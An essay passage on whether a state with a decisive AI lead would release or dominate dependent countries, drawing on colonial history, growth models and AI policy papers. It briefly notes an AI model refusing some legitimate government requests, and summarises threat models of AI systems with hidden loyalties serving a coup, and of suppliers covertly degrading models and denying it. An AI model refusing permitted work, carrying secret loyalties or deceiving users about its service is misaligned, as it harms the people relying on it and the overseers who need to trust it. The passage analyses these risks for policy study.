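A country does not become sovereign just because the leader discards it. A country that has nothing the leader wants might run its own courts, taxes and schools for decades, but only because nobody wanted to overrule it. If prospectors then found a large lithium deposit, the leader could step in, and the country would be no more able to resist than before. Guinea, by contrast, was able to keep to a decision that France opposed in 1958, even though France abandoned it as a punishment.

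Release for lack of value isn't certain either, since Britain kept British Honduras for fear of leaving a vacuum.

An AI leader might also want control in order to stop others from catching up, a motive that mattered much less to the colonial powers. Forethought thinks one country could outgrow the rest only if it kept them from copying its technology, which would take a very large effort. The government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies. It might also demand a veto over other countries' data centres, chip factories and AI research, and leave everything else to them. That would resemble a protectorate in which the protecting power reserved AI as well as defence and foreign affairs. The leader could describe this as respect for self-government, but the other countries would still be dependents.

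### Would fast growth end overstretch?

Overstretch depends on how fast the cost of commitments grows compared with income, so even a state with very fast growth can become overstretched. Suppose commitments take 5 percent of national income and the economy grows by 30 percent a year. If the cost of commitments grows by 20 percent a year, their share of income falls to 2.2 percent in ten years. If it grows by 35 percent a year, their share rises to 7.3 percent.

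A leader whose AI nobody could copy would escape much of the rising cost of staying ahead that Gilpin described.

Forethought describes a way in which a leader might pull so far ahead that the budget hardly mattered. When all economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. But AI that could do all human work, including physical work, would let a country turn output directly into more workers. The workers would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy grew. The essay illustrates this with the equation

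Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. If k is 0.0005 and the leader starts with an output of 60 and the rest of the world with a combined output of 40, they initially grow at 3 and 2 percent a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
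|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

No real economy could follow this curve to the end, since the leader's output becomes infinite a few months later. The leader also has to start with more than half of world output, or the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought suggests that an AI lead could raise this to about 70 percent, by analogy with Britain's eightfold rise during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, so they could start as a bloc. But members might hesitate, because once the bloc had outgrown the rest of the world, some of them could outgrow their partners in the same way.

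Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly. If they are wrong, and one state comes to produce fifty times as much as all others combined, it could afford to control the whole world with a small part of its income. But it would also gain little, because the other economies together would add only 2 percent to its own. Domestic politics might then decide the dependents' future, as Kahler argued it did for the British and French colonies.

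In 1946 Britain was short of troops as well as money, and had no spare divisions to send to India. A state far ahead in AI, however rich, could still run short of chips in a given year, or of people it trusted to check what its systems were doing abroad. Its senior ministers would also have limited time, as Attlee's did.

### How long could the lead last?

A leading state's reasons for keeping or releasing dependents depend on how long it expects to stay ahead. Current evidence on how long a lead would last is mixed, because AI models spread quickly but the means of making and running them do not.

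If the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling as fast as *The Price of Progress* estimates, a small state may be able to afford in two or three years what only the leader can afford this year. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, compares models by how people vote between their answers. In March 2026 the top American model scored 1,503 and the best model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 1,424. Under the chess rating formula usually applied to such scores, people would prefer the American model about 61 percent of the time. That is a small gap, although popularity in conversation is a poor measure of skill at hacking or research.

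The gap in hardware is far larger. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that it has roughly 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028, which would still be far less than Colossus 2 has.

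In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls restrict its supply of memory and manufacturing equipment. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

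China has plenty of electricity. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* that its huge expansion of power generation could help narrow the gap with the US in AI. Its power supply will matter more if energy becomes scarcer than chips.

So far the shortage of hardware has held Chinese developers back by only months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months, as the United States tightens export controls and American companies try to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. A nine-month lead is far from a decisive advantage while AI keeps improving at close to its present pace.

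It could become one if AI greatly accelerated research. A reader replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong argued that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If the leader made progress a hundred times faster than normal, a secret that took six months to leak would be the equivalent of fifty years old. Rivals could also use AI to speed up their spying and copying, but probably not a hundredfold, since they would still have to build the factories. Forethought expects the technology to spread a good deal by default. Companies in the leading country would compete to sell AI abroad, and buyers could take robots apart or train their own models on the output of the leader's models. In the German example, many of the new robots would be in Germany from the start.

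A state's lead over weak countries can last for generations even if strong rivals soon catch up. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* notes that income per person in Britain was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. Germany and the United States, by contrast, caught up with Britain within a century or so. Britain was still far richer than India and Nigeria when they became independent in 1947 and 1960, so a lasting economic lead over a dependent doesn't prevent a state from releasing it.

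A leader that felt sure of staying ahead could let dependents go at little risk, because it could take them back whenever it liked. They would stay independent only as long as it chose to let them. A leader that expected rivals to catch up would have a reason to take what it wanted while it still could. Britain did this on a small scale when it detached the Chagos Islands from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent. Forethought describes an extreme case in which a country uses a temporary lead to claim the resources of the solar system. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected the rest would stay ahead for good. That country would also have much less use for anyone else's land or minerals.

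A state can also keep its dependents long after it loses its lead. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, but the British Empire was at its largest after the First World War.

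## Would voters, norms or rivals still press such a state to let go?

If AI made it cheap to control other countries, a government would no longer have to release them to save money. It might still do so if its citizens objected, its leaders thought foreign rule was wrong, or a rival was competing for the dependents. Kahler argued that politics decided what happened to the colonies once they mattered little to the economy, so these pressures could even become more important when control is cheap. But each pressure worked largely through people the dominant state needed, and AI could reduce that need.

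### Why rulers listened to their own people

Citizens had reason to object to colonial wars because they paid the taxes and their sons did the fighting. Some could also stop the wars, as French conscripts showed in 1961 and Portuguese officers in 1974. A garrison of machines would have no families at home and could not refuse an order for reasons of its own.

Even without robots, a lower risk to soldiers has weakened a legal check on war. Under American law, hostilities can last only about 60 days without Congress's approval. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the limit did not apply to its air campaign in Libya, partly because it had no ground troops there and had suffered no casualties.

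*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern states serve their citizens largely because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff government offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that it restrains even dictators, who need human police. They draw a comparison with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tax their people little. The people therefore take less part in politics, and the rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The argument resembles Robinson's about local intermediaries, but applies to the metropole's own citizens.

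Wages make up about 60 percent of American national income, so if the government taxes all income at the same rate, they supply about 60 percent of its revenue. Suppose AI does so much of the work that wages fall to 10 percent of income. A tax strike by every worker would then cost the government 10 percent of its revenue instead of 60 percent.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe two ways in which human security forces restrain a government. The government can't treat them or their families too badly, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual officers can refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both restraints. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them and carry out the law, and would lose less by ignoring the voters.

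There are good reasons to doubt that voters would lose their influence so completely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Governments in existing democracies also don't provide only for the people they depend on. They spend heavily on pensions because retired people vote, though most do no paid work and could not serve in the army. Norway has earned vast sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. Its elections and courts were well established before the oil arrived, which suggests that a democracy with strong institutions could survive a similar change in its income. But Norway still needs human police and soldiers, so its example doesn't show whether democracy would survive if AI replaced them too.

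*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a faster way for voters to lose control. Anyone seizing power has so far needed many others to cooperate, but a leader could replace those people with AI systems loyal to the leader alone. Someone could also build secret loyalties into systems that the army later adopts, or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The paper recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and that several independent bodies have access to the best models. If a small group did take over the leading state, that group would decide what happened to the state's dependents.

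### What voters might want

Voters who kept their influence might not use it to free dependents. Democratic Athens in the fifth century BC collected tribute from its allies, paid thousands of poorer citizens to row its warships, and used force against allies that tried to leave. If a leading state paid its citizens an income partly from what it took abroad, they would have a personal interest in keeping control, as the settlers in Algeria did. If control cost more than it brought in, they would want the government to spend the money on them instead.

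The owners of AI companies might care more than anyone about an occupation, because they would pay much of the tax and supply the computing power. A handful of companies could easily organise against an occupation that took chips away from paying customers, but they would support one that gave them a captive market.

Courts have mostly protected the metropole's own citizens. In the Insular Cases, which began in 1901, the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not fully apply in newly acquired territories such as Puerto Rico. A judge who can stop a government from spying on its own people may still have no authority over what it does in a client state.

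### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Developers could restrain a government by refusing to supply AI for some purposes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this with the Pentagon. The undisputed facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

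In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. If Anthropic did not agree by 27 February, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national defence needs. The court later called these threats inconsistent, since the first treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as essential.

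Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon soon set a 180-day deadline for removing them. OpenAI stepped in within hours, according to *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026). By early May seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

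The courts disagreed about whether the government had acted legally. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. A week later the Pentagon said the company was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under another law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request, but the ruling still stood in late November.

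By then the Pentagon had other suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the switch away from Anthropic was nearly complete. In October the technology chief of Palantir, a defence software company, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without affecting operations (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir supplies the Pentagon and has an interest in saying so, but its claim fits Vincent's report.

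Anthropic kept its two limits, and the government did not carry out its threat to compel the company. But the Pentagon did not go without AI for long, because other companies were willing to sell it. A developer is a veto player only if the government can't replace it. If five suitable developers each had a 70 percent chance of refusing a certain use, and decided independently, all five would refuse only 17 percent of the time. Having more suppliers therefore makes it easier for a government to get what it wants, unlike having more veto players, which made it harder to withdraw from a colony.

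If one company were far ahead of the others, its refusal would matter much more, but the government would also have a much stronger reason to compel it or take it over. The refusal might hold if the company's engineers would not work under compulsion and nobody else understood the systems well enough to run them. Those engineers, a few thousand people, would have some of the power that conscripts once had. They would lose much of it once AI could do their work too.

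Anthropic's limits would also have given people in other countries little protection, even if every developer had adopted them. The rule on surveillance covered Americans, and the contract expressly allowed foreign intelligence work. The rule on autonomous weapons would have covered foreigners, but Anthropic defended it partly by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, an argument that better models would weaken. A developer that wanted to protect dependents would need rules about foreign occupation and coercion, and would have to keep them even when its models could easily do such work.

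### Conviction without an audience

Shaming works mainly on leaders who want something from those who disapprove, and a state with a decisive AI lead would want less from others. It might still need Dutch machines and Korean memory to make its chips, and while it did, it would have to care somewhat what the Dutch and Koreans thought. Once it could make everything itself, foreign disapproval would have few consequences.

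Leaders could still let go because they think foreign rule is wrong, as Whitlam did in Papua New Guinea. They could believe this even if it were easy to maintain. A leader whose state had a secure advantage could act on that belief at less risk than any colonial power faced, because no rival could fill the kind of power vacuum that Eden feared in 1952.

Leaders have also defended empire out of sincere conviction, as British officials did when they argued that Africans were not ready to govern themselves. A government whose AI systems cured more patients and caught more corrupt officials than the local ministries could make the same argument with better evidence. Opponents of colonial rule held that good government is no substitute for self-government, and the UN accepted this principle in its 1960 declaration. It is impossible to predict from a state's power whether a future leader would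 accept it too.

### Could AI or law carry the norm forward?

People who hold a conviction eventually leave office or die, and their successors may not share it. One possible answer is to write the norm into institutions that last longer. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution running on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could keep pursuing almost any set of values for at least millions of years. This claim is about what the technology would allow, and the paper treats whether it would be good or likely as separate questions.

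The argument has three parts. First, the institution has to preserve a detailed statement of its values. Computers can do this by storing several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each of three copies has a 1 percent chance of being damaged at a given point before the next check, the chance that at least two are damaged there is about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, the chance that at least three are damaged there is about 1 in 100,000.

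Next, the institution has to apply those values to cases nobody foresaw. A written constitution can't do this alone, because later judges may misread it or bend it to their own purposes. AI systems that understood what the founders meant, and had no ambitions of their own, could settle new cases as the founders would have wished.

Finally, the institution has to prevent others from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues list the main causes of instability in past institutions, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favour new values. An institution that faced no stronger power and whose officials never aged would avoid several of these.

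The same sources of instability helped end the empires. American power destroyed Japan's empire, and Gorbachev came to power only after three elderly Soviet leaders had died in less than three years. The rise of the self-determination norm was a change in values. An institution of this kind could therefore indefinitely protect either a people's right to leave or a metropole's claim to rule them.

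Its founders might also preserve the wrong version of the norm. With this technology, the governments of 1919 might have made the League of Nations' "sacred trust" permanent and left the ruling powers to decide when a people was ready for independence. Even the 1960 declaration condemned attempts to break up existing countries, so an AI system that enforced it faithfully might side with a government against a region that wanted independence. There is no agreed definition of "a people" that would settle all such cases.

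A more modest approach would be to build refusals into ordinary AI systems, so that they would not help rule another country by force. Unlike Anthropic's contract, this would not depend on anyone monitoring the user. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The refusals took effect immediately, but the developer could remove them. A government that controlled the developer, or had its own copy of the model and the skill to retrain it, could do the same.

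Laws have a similar weakness. Congress could have repealed the Tydings–McDuffie Act, which lasted partly because powerful American lobbies supported it. A law or an AI system would restrain the leading state more reliably if any change needed the consent of other countries that each had some means of blocking it. The leading state would have to accept this arrangement before its advantage became decisive, while others could still bargain, or accept it later by choice. Once the advantage was decisive, other countries could object to a change but not prevent it. South Africa's long refusal to give up Namibia shows that a written trust does little when nobody is both able and willing to enforce it.

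### With no other patron

By definition, a rival can't protect a dependent from a state with a decisive AI advantage in any matter that state chooses to contest. This greatly reduces what the dependent can bargain for. In the earlier example, a rival offers the client $150 million a year and switching costs the client $30 million, so the patron has to pay $120 million to keep it. If the client thinks the rival has only an even chance of delivering, the offer is worth $75 million and the patron can keep the client for $45 million. If the client puts the chance at one in five, the patron doesn't have to offer anything.

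*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes how the rival's promises could become worthless. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the country with the best systems also improves them fastest, so its lead grows until it can prevail over everyone else. A smaller country might join one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". This works only if the patron reaches the decisive technology first, keeps control of its own AI, and avoids a devastating war with a rival that would rather attack than lose. If the patron has a 50 percent chance of winning the race and an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the other two conditions, the wager succeeds 32 percent of the time. Even if it succeeds, the paper concludes, the ally would have "absolutely no recourse" if its patron violated its sovereignty.

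The paper's model assumes that access to AI determines almost everything else, and its predictions become much less definite if progress stalls before AI can automate AI research. A country without recourse could also remain independent because its patron left it alone. The superpowers kept some clients mainly because they feared the other side would get them, as Washington did with Mobutu's Zaire. Without a rival, that motive would disappear, and so would the dependent's bargaining power.

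A dominant state could also make other states release their dependents, as the United States helped to do in Indonesia. Nobody could put the same pressure on the dominant state itself.

### Two AI powers

Today the United States and China both supply advanced AI, which gives other countries some choice. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) considers four strategies for middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but too little to match the two leaders. They can specialise in something the leaders need, align with one of the leaders, pool resources with other countries, or hedge by buying from several suppliers.

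The United Arab Emirates chose alignment. It gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for access to advanced American models and a large data centre project, and it had money and energy to bargain with. Chatham House calls the country a valued partner, "not a vassal state". But alignment depends on the superpower remaining willing to provide access. Hedging keeps more options open, though making different countries' systems work together takes a lot of technical skill, and each supplier may distrust a customer that also buys from the others.

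Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The episode showed the danger of relying on one supplier, since Washington could quickly cut off foreign users. But it also cut off American customers, who would have a reason to oppose such measures if they became frequent.

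A government could also weaken a dependent's AI without openly cutting it off. Gupta warns that a supplier could slow its service, reduce a model's accuracy or substitute an older version, and then deny having done so. An American company can sue its own government, as Anthropic did, but a foreign army that buys the company's models has no comparable remedy. Gupta doubts that buying from China would solve the problem, because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state's security services.

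Chinese developers do publish AI models close to the best available, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. This gives China something to offer that a Cold War patron could not. Egypt needed Soviet spare parts to keep its Soviet aircraft flying, but a downloaded model keeps working even if its maker objects. A country still needs chips to run the model, and the model soon falls behind newer ones. Downloading therefore makes it easier to leave a patron but gives little protection against an opponent with much better AI.

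Both powers are trying to organise their followers. The United States leads Pax Silica, an AI supply-chain agreement with 24 signatories, and in July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both. According to Brookings, a draft State Department letter says that signing Pax Silica is incompatible with belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter. The wording would cover a joint project between Europe and Japan as well as a Chinese one. If Washington enforced it, countries would find it harder to change patrons or build their own alternatives.

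Middle powers could withhold the chip-making machines, wafers and memory that American AI depends on. Brookings advises them not to present this as a threat, because that would invite a confrontation, but the leading state knows it needs these supplies. A poor country without such industries can gain from competition between the two powers only if at least one of them wants its minerals, territory or support.

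The two powers could also agree to stop competing, as Britain and France did over Egypt and Morocco in 1904. An agreement that let each AI power act as it liked in its own region would remove most of a dependent's choices long before either had a decisive lead.

### How the three pressures change with the lead

No state has had a decisive AI lead, so every judgement in the table is inferred from the cases and sources above. A partial lead means at least one rival can still help dependents effectively. A temporary decisive lead is one the leading state expects to lose. The judgements about a lasting lead are the least certain because they depend most on who governs the leading state.

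| Pressure | Partial lead (argument) | Temporary decisive lead (argument) | Lasting decisive lead (argument) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics at home | Fairly strong. Control still takes soldiers, money and willing companies, so those who bear the burden can object. | Weaker. Few soldiers die, and ministers can say there is no time to lose. Elections and courts can still change the policy. | Anything from strong to absent. Voters can demand release if elections still decide who governs, but not if a small group controls the AI. |
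| Norms | Moderate where little is at stake. The state still wants trade, allies and supplies from countries that may disapprove. | Mixed. The state can ignore criticism for now, but it may want goodwill for the time after its lead ends. | Almost no pressure from foreign opinion. Release depends on leaders' convictions and on any limits they cannot rewrite alone. |
| Rivals | Strong, but in both directions. Competition can bring dependents better offers or harsher control. | Weak for now. Dependents may hold out for a rival to catch up, which gives the leader a reason to secure what it wants early. | None. Dependents have no other patron, and the leader has no rival to keep out. |
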